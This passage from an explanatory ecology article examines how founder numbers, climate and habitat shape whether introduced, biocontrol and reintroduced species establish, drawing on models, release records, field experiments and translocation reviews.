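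They acknowledge that cause and effect could run the other way, with people introducing good invaders more often, but two kinds of evidence persuaded them that numbers matter anyway. The first comes from accidental introductions, where people don't choose the species. Nature reserves with more visitors have more foreign species, and so do countries that import more goods. The second comes from experiments with biological control agents, which found that larger releases succeed more often. The case for using propagule pressure as a baseline, or null model, is strong, but it doesn't show that numbers matter more than anything else. A researcher can test the null model, reject it and conclude that climate explains most of the outcomes.

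Some species traits seem to matter even after researchers account for numbers. In *Determinants of vertebrate invasion success in Europe and North America*, Jeschke and Strayer (2006) tested 20 factors on all 2,362 species of freshwater fish, mammals and birds native to either continent. The two strongest were propagule pressure and human affiliation, which covers pets, domestic animals and species that live around people, like the house mouse. Both remained the strongest when the researchers analysed all the factors together, so affiliated species did not succeed only because people moved more of them. Hunted species were much more likely than others to be introduced but tended to do worse afterwards.

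Propagule pressure ranked above the other 18 factors, which covered hunting, population size and extent, diet, body size and life history. None of those factors described the place of release, so the comparison did not include climate there.

### When the site is unsuitable

The basic extinction formula assumes that a founder has the same chance everywhere. Duncan and colleagues showed in 2014 what happens to the curve when sites differ. In the simplest case, only a share s of the sites is suitable, and every release elsewhere fails. If q is the chance that one founder at a suitable site leaves no lasting line, then for N founders:

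probability of establishment = s · (1 − q^N)

The table uses q = 0.95, so a single founder at a suitable site has a 5 percent chance.

| Founders | All sites suitable (s = 1) | Half of sites suitable (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 20% |
| 30 | 79% | 39% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 50% |

When half the sites are unsuitable, no number of founders can raise the average success rate above 50 percent. Adding founders also changes why releases fail. Of 100 releases with ten founders each, 80 fail: 50 because the site is unsuitable and 30 through bad luck. Of 100 releases with 100 founders each, 50 fail, nearly all because of the site. Duncan and colleagues could therefore conclude that unfavourable environments are often the major cause of failure, even though founding numbers have a large effect at good sites in their model.

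Real sites are rarely either perfect or hopeless, so the full model lets a single founder's chance, p, vary gradually from site to site. It describes that variation with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, which has two parameters, α and β. The average value of p is α/(α + β), and:

probability of establishment = 1 − B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

Here B is the beta function. When α is 1, the formula reduces to N/(N + β). With β = 19, the average founder still has a 5 percent chance, but most sites are worse than average and a few are much better. Ten founders succeed 34 percent of the time and 100 succeed 84 percent of the time. A 95 percent chance requires 361 founders, compared with 59 if all sites were the same.

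Australia's dung beetles are a good test because CSIRO, the national research agency, released them across the continent between 1969 and 1984 to break down cattle dung. Duncan (2016) compared two species in *How propagule size and environmental suitability jointly determine establishment success* and found very different results for each.

*Onthophagus gazella* established in 223 of 293 releases, which ranged from 53 to 7,380 beetles. Climate almost completely determined the outcome, and the number released hardly mattered. All 37 releases failed where the wettest three months averaged below 15°C, and all 172 succeeded where they averaged above 25°C. If one successful and one failed release are picked at random, ranking them by number of beetles puts the success higher 55 percent of the time, and ranking them by temperature does so 96 percent of the time. Guessing would be right half the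 time.

*Onitis alexis* established in 46 of 98 releases of 60 to 2,000 beetles. Its sites were all poor, though establishment was possible at each, and a single beetle had on average only a 0.19 percent chance of founding a population. If that chance were the same at every site, a release of 60 beetles would succeed 11 percent of the time, a release of 500 would succeed 61 percent of the time, and a release of 2,000 would succeed 98 percent of the time. In the data, the number of beetles released and rainfall predicted success about equally well, with scores of 65 and 64 percent, and the two together scored 73 percent.

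Duncan chose these species to show a contrast, so they don't indicate which pattern is more common. No release was as small as a handful of beetles, and numbers might have mattered for *O. gazella* in releases that small. But the *O. alexis* result is a reason not to treat 10 to 100 founders as a general rule, because at an average site that species would need about 365 beetles for a 50 percent chance of establishing.

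Laboratory work with fruit flies supports the idea that the number of founders matters most in mediocre conditions. In *Propagule pressure helps overcome adverse environmental conditions during population establishment*, Saccaggi, Wilson and Terblanche (2021) varied the temperature, the number of founders and the number of introductions. Temperature had the largest effect. The number of founders made almost no difference at the best temperatures, but larger groups did better at harsh ones, especially in the cold. Splitting the flies into several introductions helped them in the cold but hurt them in the heat.

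*Herping the African Continent*, a review of foreign reptiles and amphibians in Africa, states that a species cannot establish in an unsuitable climate or habitat, whatever its propagule pressure. The green iguana, for example, would suit the climate of western and central Africa but not that of southern Africa. The review also suggests that low numbers may be the main reason most reptiles that escape from terrariums fail to establish. The two explanations are compatible, since an escaped pet can be in the wrong climate, on its own, or both.

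### Why experiments show a steeper curve

Founding numbers have a much larger effect in the experiments than in the records of bird releases. In the 832 historical releases, a tenfold increase in the number of birds multiplied the odds of success by 1.4, or by 2.6 after allowing for species and place. In the experiments, a tenfold increase in founders multiplied the odds by 11.1. Moulton and Cropper disputed the analysis of the bird releases with Blackburn and colleagues. The next table starts each curve at 20 percent for ten founders to make the shapes easy to compare.

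| | 10 founders | 100 founders | 1,000 founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, all sites suitable | 20% | 89% | 100% |
| Experiments | 20% | 74% | 97% |
| Formula, half of sites suitable | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Bird releases, allowing for species and place | 20% | 40% | 63% |
| Bird releases, no allowance | 20% | 26% | 33% |

Unsuitable sites probably explain much of the gap. Experimenters usually keep a species in conditions where it can live, so most failures are due to small numbers and bad luck. People who released birds often chose places where the birds could not survive, and releases there failed whatever their size. Even in the experiments, the chance of establishment rises less steeply with founding numbers than it does in the formula with identical sites, presumably because conditions and founders varied somewhat in the laboratory too.

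Allowing for place made the bird curve steeper, as this explanation predicts, but it was still much less steep than the curves from the experiments. That may be because the analysis recorded place only by country or island territory. Minnesota and Florida are in the same country, and a bird suited to one may die in the other. Errors in the old counts would also flatten the curve.

The very large bird releases are probably not the main reason for the difference. In *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations*, Blackburn and colleagues analysed the releases of 2 to 49 birds separately, allowing for species and place. The slope was 0.89, almost the same as the 0.96 for all releases. The estimate is imprecise, but even the top of its range, about 1.5, is below the experimental slope of 2.41.

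In one field experiment, the researchers set the founding numbers, as in a laboratory, but the sites and the weather varied, as they did for the birds. Memmott, Craze and colleagues reported in 2005 that they had released a sap-sucking insect at 55 sites in New Zealand. After five years, the insects were still present at two of the ten sites meant to get two insects and at eight of the ten meant to get 90, according to data that Duncan and colleagues published in an appendix to their 2014 paper. The odds of persisting rose roughly fivefold for each tenfold increase in founders.

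Experiments also measure success over a shorter time. A population in a jar counts as established if it lasts for a set period longer than one generation, while a bird population had to last until somebody recorded it, often decades later. Over a longer period, bad years and new predators are more likely to destroy even populations that started large.

These differences in slope are consistent with the meta-analysis, which found no difference between experiments and historical records. The meta-analysis compared correlations, which depend on how much the founding numbers vary as well as on the slope. Slopes of 2.41 and 0.96 can give about the same correlation if founding numbers vary two and a half times as much, on a logarithmic scale, in the data with the gentler slope. This is plausible because the bird releases ranged from two birds to many thousands.

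### What "strongest predictor" can mean

In 2019, David Redding and colleagues published the largest comparison of numbers, place and species for birds. They compiled 4,346 introductions from around the world, and their best model covered 1,530 of them. They sorted the possible causes of success into three groups: features of the introduction, such as the number of birds; of the species, such as its life history; and of the location, such as how closely its environment resembled the native range. The location features together explained the most variation in success, but, as Blackburn and colleagues pointed out, propagule pressure explained more than any other single variable.

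Both statements can be true, because one compares groups of variables and the other compares single variables. Suppose eight features of the location each explain 4 percent of the variation and the number of birds explains 12 percent. The location then explains 32 percent in total, but each feature explains only a third as much as the number of birds.

Comparing groups of variables favours larger groups, because more variables can explain more of the outcome. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting invasion success of naturalized cultivated plants in China*, found that a group's importance depended mainly on how many variables it contained. Comparing single variables favours founding numbers, because they take only one measurement to describe, while climate takes several. Winter temperature and average temperature overlap, so a model without one can still use the other, and each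 looks unimportant on its own. This probably explains why the groups in the Chinese data were 13.5 to 17.7 times as important as the sum of their separate variables.

How the variables are grouped also affects each group's total. *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* uses several of Redding's leading variables, including the number of other introduced species already established at a site. It classes this number as a feature of the introduction because it depends on the date. The number could just as well be classed as a feature of the place, which would make place look stronger and the introduction weaker.

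Putting every variable on the same scale shows how much a typical difference in each one changes the outcome. Broennimann, Petitpierre and colleagues (2021) did this for 979 introductions of 173 mammal species in *Distance to native climatic niche margins explains establishment success of alien mammals*. They measured how far the climate at each release site fell inside or outside the species' native range of climates. The number of animals released had the largest effect (0.56), compared with 0.31 for climate. Species with large native ranges were less likely to establish (−0.43), which the researchers suspect reflects gaps in their knowledge of species with small ranges.

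That ranking is uncertain. The 95 percent interval is 0.15 to 1.00 for numbers and 0.01 to 0.55 for climate, so climate could matter as much as numbers or more. People had also released most of the mammals on purpose, and about 70 percent of the sites were within the species' native climate range. Broennimann and colleagues expect that climate would have had a larger effect if all the introductions had been accidental, because more animals would have arrived in the wrong climate.

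A climate match is not always necessary, since 24 percent of the introductions succeeded at sites outside the native climate range. A species' native range may be smaller than the area it could tolerate, for example because competitors or mountains keep it out of places where it could live. The native range is therefore a useful guide to which sites are suitable, but a site that doesn't match it may still be suitable.

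As the mammal data illustrate, a factor can explain differences in outcome only if it varies in the data. In the earlier formula, ten founders have a 40 percent chance at a suitable site, 100 founders have a 99 percent chance, and all releases fail at unsuitable sites. If people make all their releases at suitable sites, half with ten animals and half with 100, founding numbers explain every predictable difference in success. If people release 100 animals every time but make half the releases at unsuitable sites, the site explains all of them. The two cases differ only in how many animals people chose to release and where.

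So no fixed share of establishment success is "due to" numbers. In the same example, going from ten founders to 100 raises the chance of establishment by 59 percentage points at a suitable site and not at all at an unsuitable one. Duncan recommends that researchers model how numbers and the environment combine, instead of ranking them as separate causes. A government that wants to prevent invasions may find it more useful to ask which factor it can change. It can inspect cargo and limit imports, but it can't make the climate less suitable, so reducing numbers can be the best policy even where climate explains more of past outcomes.

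### Recent tests on plants

Studies of plants since 2024 differ over which factor matters most, possibly in part because they compare different ranges of places. Fertakos and Bradley (2024), in *Propagule pressure from historic U.S. plant sales explains establishment but not invasion*, studied foreign ornamental plants sold in the United States. Propagule pressure predicted establishment better than time since introduction, and a species was likely to establish if people had introduced it to as few as eight locations. In New Zealand, *Historical frequency of plants in nursery catalogues predicts likelihood of naturalization* (2025) used catalogues from the 1860s to the 1990s and also found that plants nurseries offered more often were more likely to establish.

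*Ecological similarities and dissimilarities between donor and recipient regions* (2025), a global comparison, instead found that the strongest predictors of establishment were how similar the climate was to that of the plant's native region and how much the two regions differed in native plant diversity. Introduced plants did better where there were fewer native species than in their home region. Climates differ far more across the world than within New Zealand, so climate could explain more of the variation in the global results.

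Founding numbers seem to matter much less after a plant has established. In Fertakos and Bradley's data, introduction history was a poor predictor of which species became invasive. Pfadenhauer, DiRenzo and Bradley (2024) found a similar pattern in *Human activity drives establishment, but not invasion, of non-native plants on islands*. Human land use, which they think reflects how many introductions took place, mattered more for establishment than for invasion (defined by harm). Warm climates and varied habitats favoured both. One likely reason founding numbers matter less after establishment is that the population produces its own seeds, which after a few generations can far outnumber those people brought.

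## Releases of biological control agents

Biological control agents are natural enemies that people release against pests and weeds, and those who release them try to get the species, the place and the numbers right. Most agents are insects from the region where the pest originated. Entomologists collect candidates there, quarantine them, test which other species they would attack, breed the ones that pass, and release them where the pest is common.

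Releases of biological control agents avoid many of the usual causes of failure. The agent's food is plentiful, and experts choose the site and the season and usually release many individuals. They also usually keep records of failures. But they want a species that harms the pest and leaves other species alone, so they may pass over hardier candidates that would establish more easily.

### Establishment and control

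BIOCAT is a worldwide database of insects that people have released to control other insects. It lists 6,158 introductions up to 2010, of which 2,007, or 33 percent, led to permanent establishment. Older estimates are similar. Vercken and colleagues cite a 1979 review by Hall and Ehler, among others, for a rate of up to 30 percent.

Agents released against weeds establish about twice as often. A world catalogue of weed agents lists 1,555 releases through 2012, of which 982, or 63 percent, established, close to the 61 percent that Williamson treated as an exception to the tens rule. Of the 468 species released, 332, or 71 percent, established somewhere. The online version, *Biological Control of Weeds* (Winston, Day and colleagues, 2020), marks each release as established, not established or unknown.

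An agent that establishes may still do little to control the pest. The next table counts control as successful if people needed other methods, such as spraying, much less often or not at all.

| | Against insect pests, to 2010 | Against weeds, to 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Introductions | 6,158 | 1,555 |
| Established | 2,007 (33%) | 982 (63%) |
| Successful control | 620 (10%) | 225 (14%) |
| Successes as a share of established introductions | 31% | 24% |

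The last figure for weeds excludes 42 releases that were too recent to judge. Agents released against weeds establish more often, but those that establish are no more likely to control their target by this standard.

The gorse thrips is a tiny insect that feeds on gorse, a thorny European shrub. Landcare Research's *Gorse thrips* reports that it was first imported in 1989, was released widely, and now lives throughout New Zealand. But it has not controlled gorse, perhaps because mites eat the thrips. In laboratory tests, Lam and Paynter (2019), in *Predation, prey preference and reproduction of predatory mites Amblydromalus limonicus*, found that three species of mite could feed and breed on young thrips.

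*An Alternative Perspective for the Theory of Biological Control* (Mills, 2018) gives a failure rate of 74 percent for agent species used against insects and other arthropods, or 1,764 of 2,384. The 1,764 appears to be BIOCAT's 2,384 species minus its 620 successful introductions. A species that controlled a pest in five countries would then count as five successes, so the share of species that never controlled a pest is almost certainly higher than 74 percent. The paper's 62 percent failure rate for agents used against weeds does count species throughout.

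BIOCAT also counts each combination of agent, country and first year as one "introduction", even if it included many releases at different sites. The 293 Australian releases of the dung beetle *Onthophagus gazella* could therefore count as a single success, although 70 of them failed. The success rate per release may be lower than 33 percent as a result.

The 33 percent establishment rate could be too high or too low. BIOCAT's compilers suspect that researchers publish successes more often than failures, which would make the rate too high. But the calculation also counts introductions with unknown outcomes as failures, which could make it too low. For agents released against leaf-mining flies, about 30 percent of outcomes are unknown. If the same were true of the whole database, excluding them would raise the establishment rate to 47 percent.

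Expert planning probably helps these insects establish, but comparing them with all introduced insects can't show how much. The National Academies give establishment rates of about 33 percent for carefully selected agents and 10 percent for introduced insects in general. The 10 percent figure comes from a 1996 paper that Williamson co-wrote, and later tests of his rule found a rate of about 23 percent for invertebrates. It is also unknown how many accidental arrivals died out unseen.

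### Experiments with release size

Biological control lets researchers vary release size outdoors, where weather and predators can still kill the insects. Memmott, Fowler and Hill (1998) did this with gorse thrips in New Zealand and found that larger releases were more likely to establish.

In *Experimental Invasions Using Biological Control Introductions* (1999), Fritzi Grevstad tested two species of leaf beetle that eat purple loosestrife, a European plant that had invaded North American wetlands. Memmott and colleagues (2005) ran a field experiment with a psyllid, a sap-sucking insect that feeds on the shrub broom. In *Probing the role of propagule pressure, stochasticity, and Allee effects on invasion* (2021), Williams, Brockerhoff and colleagues released a Brazilian leaf beetle on potted tradescantia, a garden plant that has become a forest weed in New Zealand.

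| Experiment | Insects per release | Sites | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grevstad, loosestrife beetles | 20, 60, 180 or 540 | 36 | 3 years |
| Memmott and colleagues, broom psyllid | 2, 4, 10, 30, 90 or 270 | 55 | 5 years |
| Williams and colleagues, tradescantia beetle | 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 | 30 | 19 weeks |

Larger releases were more likely to establish in all three experiments. In the psyllid experiment, release size affected survival only in the first year, when most colonies shrank. Colonies that survived that year began to grow exponentially and had a 96 percent chance of surviving from then on, as long as nothing destroyed the site.

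The risk of losing the site itself stayed the same throughout. Williams and colleagues reported that about 30 percent of the psyllid sites were lost within five years, or roughly 7 percent a year.

In the tradescantia experiment, all ten releases of 32 or 64 beetles succeeded, compared with nine of the 20 smaller ones. Every group of 16 or fewer had equal numbers of males and females, so none failed because it started with only one sex. At four of the failed sites, the beetles vanished within a week. At the others, they often fed and laid eggs for weeks, but none of their young reached the pupal stage.

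The test was lenient because a release counted as successful if even one of its offspring reached that stage in the first season, and the experiment ended before winter. The results suggested that 40 beetles might be enough, but the researchers recommended at least 100 because they expected losses over winter. New Zealand's control programme had used about 200 per release and established the beetle at several sites, especially in the warmer north.

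Why small groups fail is less clear from these experiments. The loosestrife beetles multiplied faster per individual after larger releases, which suggests an Allee effect, but the psyllids showed no sign of one. The tradescantia beetles grew fastest per individual after releases of intermediate size, which could mean that small groups suffered from an Allee effect and large ones from crowding on the one-square-metre plots.

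That evidence is weak, because a humped curve fitted the growth rates only slightly better than a straight line and explained about 17 percent of the variation. To include extinct populations, the researchers also had to give them an artificial growth rate, and all of those populations came from releases of 16 or fewer. Bad luck alone could produce much the same curve, and Williams and colleagues say they could not fully separate the two explanations.

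### Dividing a limited stock

In Memmott's experiment, 80 percent of releases of 90 psyllids survived for five years, compared with 20 percent of releases of two. At those rates, an entomologist with 90 psyllids would end up with 0.8 colonies on average by releasing them together and nine by releasing them in 45 pairs. Each rate comes from only ten sites, but the pairs would leave more colonies on average as long as their true success rate was above 1.8 percent.

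Dividing the stock among several sites protects against the loss of a site as well as against bad years. If three sites each have an independent 30 percent chance of being destroyed within five years, the chance that at least one survives is 97 percent.

The psyllid is a favourable case for small releases because it showed no Allee effect. Even so, most programmes can't find and monitor 45 sites, and they want the pest under control soon. Entomologists released a gall midge at 24 sites in Florida to control melaleuca, an Australian tree. The midge established at every site, but small founding populations grew more slowly than medium and large ones.

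Mills cites an analysis of 74 weed control agents in Oregon, in which the number of releases predicted establishment but their size did not. This evidence is weaker than an experiment's, because entomologists may have made more releases of agents that were already doing well. Release size does seem to matter for parasitoids, insects whose young develop in or on another insect and kill it. An analysis of 515 releases of 254 parasitoid species found that releases of more individuals were more likely to lead to establishment.

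Mills suggests that the size of each release may matter more for species that establish readily, while the number of releases may matter more for those with a poor record. More releases make sense for a species that often meets unsuitable conditions, since another site offers another chance. But if a species has a poor record because the released groups are too small for individuals to find mates, more releases of the same size would fail for the same reason.

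The best release strategy can also change during a programme as sites become occupied. *Optimal release strategies for biological control agents* describes a model by Shea and Possingham that calculates the best number and size of releases from the current state of the population, when time and insects are limited.

A 2016 analysis of weed biocontrol agents in New Zealand, by Paynter and others, found that releases of fewer than 500 individuals could establish but releases of fewer than 50 were likely to fail. Slides from the New Zealand research institute Landcare Research (2016) describe an analysis based on each agent's first release, because first releases had the best records and went to the safest sites. Later releases at riskier sites might need more insects, or might fail whatever their size.

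### Populations founded by one female

Grevstad also released 20 female loosestrife beetles, each alone and ready to lay eggs. One founded a population that lasted until the end of the study, three generations later. This 5 percent success rate is the same as the rate assumed earlier for single bees crossing the Atlantic, but with only 20 females, the true rate could be from about 0.1 to 25 percent.

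A single psyllid also founded a colony that lasted at least three years, according to Zayed and colleagues. This is possible because many female insects mate and store the sperm before they disperse. Such a female can lay fertile eggs without meeting another male, and her offspring can then mate with each other. But a spider can still end the population by eating her before she lays eggs, and any descendants start with little genetic variation.

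Other insects reproduce by parthenogenesis, in which females produce young without mating. If all the young are female, the population never depends on males and females finding each other. Zayed and colleagues mention several species of parthenogenetic wasp that entomologists bred in the laboratory from one or two females and then established in the field.

The wasps are weaker evidence that a lone female can survive outdoors, because their numbers grew in the laboratory before release. They do show that a population descended from one or two individuals can establish, though low genetic variation may cause problems later. In New Zealand, a parthenogenetic wasp at first controlled the Argentine stem weevil, a pasture pest, but the weevil, which reproduces sexually, evolved resistance in as little as seven years. Mills suggests that the wasp's asexual reproduction may have left it with too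 little variation to keep up.

At the other extreme, some agents established only after people had released tens of thousands, according to a UC Riverside account of release numbers, which describes such difficulty as a sign that the species is poorly adapted to the new place. This can distort historical records, because people may release the most insects of the species least likely to survive. A large total then reflects repeated failure. The records for birds have the opposite problem, because societies sometimes added to populations that were already thriving.

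### Why planned releases fail

Climate can cause an agent to fail even when its food is abundant. The tradescantia beetle has done less well at cooler sites in southern New Zealand, where it may complete fewer generations a year. Frost killed one of the Florida midge populations a year after it had established. Experts can reduce this risk by collecting insects from a region with a similar climate, but an unusually cold winter can still kill them.

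Predators are harder to plan for. Williams and colleagues often saw spiders and predatory mites on their plants and saw eggs and young larvae being eaten. Small groups may have suffered most, as in the model of water fleas and midge larvae. The researchers did not measure these losses, so predation is a plausible but unproven cause of the failures.

Other failures result from problems in the laboratory. Some agents are difficult to breed, which limits the size of releases. Others go dormant for part of the year and need the right temperature and day length to wake on time. If researchers don't know which day length an insect responds to, Landcare Research advises keeping it in the dark at about 4°C for more than three months, then giving it the conditions it would naturally experience at the end of dormancy.

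The weather on the day of release matters too. When researchers exposed gorse thrips to simulated rain for two hours, most of the insects that washed off the plants did so in the first half hour. Checking the forecast can help avoid such losses, but some insects also fly away from suitable sites. A wasp may reach the target pest, but its young may be unable to develop inside it.

Entomologists can list many such causes but often can't tell which one was responsible. *Biological Control Opportunities Making introductions more effective*, an older conference paper, found little hard evidence for the usual explanations or for common release practices. It recommended using releases as experiments, as Grevstad and Memmott did. *Classical biological control of insect pests of trees* reports that agents establish more often against pests of woody plants than against other pests, possibly because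 trees stay in place for years, while farmers harvest and replant many crops every season.

More careful preparation seems to have improved the results. In the 1950s and 1960s, entomologists released many insects against pests after little study, and few succeeded. In BIOCAT, the establishment rate rose each decade from then until the 1990s, when it passed 50 percent. Its compilers credit better research on the agents and their hosts. Part of the rise may instead come from reusing agents that had already worked elsewhere, since fewer programmes were achieving control of a pest for the first time.

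Mills sees little evidence that success rates have improved significantly over the long run. The two views are easier to reconcile over a full century. The 1990s were the best decade since the 1910s, but much of the later improvement made up for an earlier decline. Even in the 1990s, nearly half of the introductions failed to establish or had no known result.

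## Conservation reintroductions and translocations

A translocation is the deliberate movement of wild or captive-bred organisms for conservation. A reintroduction is a translocation that returns a species to its former range. Project managers usually choose a place where the species once lived or a similar one. They can feed the animals, protect them from predators and add more if numbers fall. Many of these projects still fail, even though the animals get more help than most introduced species do.

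Reintroduction helped save the Arabian oryx and the California condor. According to *Use of wild-caught individuals as a key factor for success*, the number of animal species in reintroduction programmes grew from 126 at the start of the 1990s to 489 by 2005.

### Surveys from 1989 to 2000

*Translocation as a species conservation tool* (Griffith, Scott and colleagues, 1989) surveyed releases of native birds and mammals in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States between 1973 and 1986. A project counted as a success if respondents reported a self-sustaining population. Releases of native game animals made up 90 percent of the total and succeeded 86 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for releases of threatened, endangered or sensitive species.

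Later papers give very different overall rates for this survey. *Relocation, repatriation, and translocation of amphibians and reptiles* (Dodd and Seigel 1991) gives 44 percent, while Vercken and colleagues cite the survey, among other sources, for a rate of "up to 30%". *Avian and Mammalian Translocations* (Wolf, Griffith and colleagues 1996) gives 66 percent. This last figure is probably the best, since Griffith worked on the survey, but it combines game animals with threatened species.

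Wolf and colleagues contacted the same programmes again in 1993. The overall success rate had risen only from 66 to 67 percent, but about 38 percent of the programmes reported a different outcome than they had six years earlier. Some populations had gone from declining to self-sustaining, and others had presumably done the reverse. The median number of animals released per programme had also risen, from 31.5 to 50.5, though the success rate barely changed. This is only weak evidence against the importance of releasing more animals, because managers may have added them mainly where populations were struggling.

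*Predictors of avian and mammalian translocation success* (Wolf, Garland and Griffith, 1998) analysed 181 programmes in three ways, one of which allowed for how closely the species were related. Three factors predicted success in all three analyses: good habitat, a release site in the core of the species' historical range, and the number of animals released.

In one of their models, moving from poor to excellent habitat multiplied the odds of success by about 5. Releasing ten times as many animals multiplied the odds by about 12 at the edge of the historical range or outside it, but by only 3 in the core. In the core, therefore, habitat quality had a larger effect than a tenfold increase in animals. The difference between core and edge is uncertain because it was not statistically significant in this model and was reversed in the analysis that allowed for relatedness.

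The habitat ratings are also open to doubt, because 64 percent of respondents relied only on their own opinion. Someone whose animals have died may be more likely to rate the habitat as poor. In addition, 35 of the 181 programmes released the same species, the wild turkey.

*An assessment of the published results of animal relocations* (Fischer and Lindenmayer, 2000) reviewed 180 published case studies rather than questionnaire responses. Reintroductions seemed to do better when managers used animals from the wild, released more than 100, or had removed the cause of the original decline. Success had not improved over two decades. Later reviews quote a success rate of 26 percent from this paper, but the outcome of 47 percent of the reintroductions was uncertain. Excluding those would raise the rate to about 49 percent.

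### Saddlebacks on Kapiti Island

The saddleback is a New Zealand forest bird that nests and sleeps in holes, often near the ground. Introduced predators wiped it out on the mainland, and by 1900 the northern subspecies survived on only one island. Conservationists have since moved birds to several other islands, with very different results. The table combines figures from Lovegrove (1991), *Saddleback Transfers from Stanley Island to Kapiti Island 1987-1989*, and Lovegrove (1996), *A comparison of the effects of predation by Norway and Polynesian rats*. All three islands in the table also had Polynesian rats, which take eggs and chicks but apparently not adult saddlebacks.

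| Island | Years | Birds released | Other introduced predators | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little Barrier | 1925 | 8 | Cats | Died out |
| Little Barrier | 1984–88 | 188 | None | About 1,500 birds |
| Cuvier | 1968 | 29 | None | About 1,000 birds |
| Kapiti | 1925 | 9 | Norway rats, probably cats | Died out by 1931 |
| Kapiti | 1981–83 | 244 | Norway rats | Failed |
| Kapiti | 1987–89 | 122 | Norway rats | Still declining in 1990 |

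On Little Barrier, the second attempt involved far more birds and no cats, so the comparison can't separate the two causes. Kapiti is more informative because the number of birds rose from 9 to 244 while the Norway rats stayed. The managers knew about the rats, but it was reasonable to think saddlebacks could live with them, because the two had apparently coexisted on the mainland for about 80 years before another species, the ship rat, arrived.

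Twenty of the first 100 birds released on Kapiti in 1981 were alive a year later, compared with about 14 of the 29 released on Cuvier. Kapiti's population failed even though it had more surviving founders.

After settling, 53 percent of the birds on Kapiti died each year, compared with 12 percent on Cuvier. To replace those losses, each pair on Kapiti had to raise slightly more than one chick a year to breeding age (2 × 0.53 = 1.06), while a pair on Cuvier needed to raise only 0.24. The Kapiti birds bred well, but rats killed too many of their young for the population to replace its losses, so extra founders could only delay extinction.

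Lovegrove tried to protect the birds without removing the rats. In 1984 he put up 60 roost boxes that rats could not easily reach, but the Kapiti birds ignored them. He then put boxes on Stanley Island, where the young forest had few natural holes, and the saddlebacks there began using them almost at once. Between 1987 and 1989 he moved 122 birds from Stanley to Kapiti, 58 of them box users. Kapiti eventually received more than 2,500 boxes. Some birds also got extra food and up to two weeks in an aviary before release.

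Birds that used the boxes survived significantly better than the others, but many fledglings slept on the ground. In the 1989–90 season, Lovegrove counted 47 known or probable deaths at roosts, 42 of them fledglings. By April 1990, 29 of the 122 birds were alive, and he warned that the species might not survive on Kapiti unless someone removed the Norway rats.

Kapiti Island had about 40 saddlebacks in 1992. In 1996, conservation staff eradicated both species of rat there. *Beyond Kapiti* (Broome, 2009) reports that the island was seven times larger than any where New Zealanders had previously attempted this, and that satellite navigation helped them spread the poison without gaps. The saddlebacks had been declining, but they soon increased from nine pairs to 20. By about 2012, the island's population was nationally important, according to Scoop's *No evidence that stoats have impacted Kapiti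 Island's birds*.

There was no comparable island where rats remained, so other changes could have helped. But the dead birds at nests and roosts, the failure of 244 founders, and the recovery after 1996 all point to rats. The island needs continued protection. A pregnant stoat probably reached it in 2009, and trappers killed three stoats there in 2011.

### When to call a release a success

Whether conservation releases have become more successful depends partly on how success is defined. Morris, Brook and colleagues (2021), in *Factors affecting success of conservation translocations of terrestrial vertebrates*, compiled 514 translocations of 293 species, excluding releases made for hunting. Of the 257 they could classify and analyse, 72 percent had succeeded. The estimated success rate rose from around 50 percent in the early 1980s to about 75 percent by 1990 and has stayed there.

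The success rate depends heavily on who reported the result. In reports collected by the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), project staff rated 92 percent of their own projects with a clear outcome as successes. Morris and colleagues classified the projects described in journal articles themselves, and the figure was 61 percent. Both figures exclude projects that were "partially successful" or unclear. Clear successes made up 45 percent of all 514 translocations.

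Many of these successes would not count as established populations. Of the 208 that came from only one of the two sources, just under a quarter had produced a population that seemed likely to last without further releases. A little over a third had produced a growing population, and about a third had shown only breeding or good early survival.

Other reviews use different standards. Bellis et al. (2019) applied a single definition of success to insect translocations and found that 52 percent of those done for conservation succeeded and 31 percent failed. *Evaluating the performance of conservation translocations in large carnivores across the world* (Thomas, van der Merwe and colleagues, 2023) counted each animal, such as a lion or cheetah, as a success if it was still alive in the wild after six months.

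| Review | Releases counted | Test of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griffith and colleagues | Threatened birds and mammals | Self-sustaining, according to respondents | 46% |
| Fischer and Lindenmayer | Reintroduced animals | Varied between case studies | 26%, with 47% uncertain |
| Bellis et al. | Insects | One standard definition | 52%, with 17% undetermined |
| Morris and colleagues | Land vertebrates | Survival, breeding, growth or a lasting population | 72%, leaving out unclear cases |
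| Thomas and colleagues | Individual large carnivores | Alive after six months | 66% |

Thomas and colleagues warn against treating survival as establishment. Only 37 percent of the animals in their study had shown reproductive behaviour, which could include simply associating with the opposite sex. The true share is probably higher, because observers miss some breeding.

Wolf, Garland and Griffith noted that, on average, the time since a population's last release in their survey had not yet exceeded the species' maximum lifespan, so some of the "self-sustaining" populations could still have included the original animals. A strict test that waits for several generations would avoid this mistake, but it could take decades for a long-lived species, and managers have to decide sooner whether to send more animals. For a species close to extinction, breeding in the wild may be worth recording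 as an achievement in itself, but it is a poor sign of establishment, since the saddlebacks on Kapiti bred every year while their numbers fell.

In an earlier version of *Lessons from a century of conservation translocations*, Morris and colleagues considered several reasons for the rise in reported success. Managers may have become more skilled, or may be avoiding risky projects. For example, releases outside a species' known range have become less common, and releases into fenced reserves have become more common. Researchers may also have loosened their definition of success. Population growth rates did not improve over time, which fits that explanation, but the measure is biased against recent projects because their animals have had less time to settle and breed.

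The clearest improvement is in the early survival of captive-born carnivores. An older review found that 32 percent of captive-born carnivores and 53 percent of wild-born ones succeeded, while Thomas and colleagues found 64 and 70 percent. The samples contained different species, so better methods may not explain the whole change. In the broader data of Morris and colleagues, projects with captive animals succeeded slightly more often than those with wild ones (76 and 70 percent), but populations founded by wild animals grew faster. Conservation releases have probably improved, though by less than the rise from 50 to 75 percent suggests.

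### How many founders are enough

Morris and colleagues found that success rose with the number of animals released up to about 20 to 50, then levelled off. It fell slightly above a few hundred, but the data include few releases that large, and Morris and colleagues suggest that some of these went to places with poor habitat or introduced predators. Their threshold is lower than the 100 animals in Fischer and Lindenmayer's review, and neither number is a safe minimum for every species.

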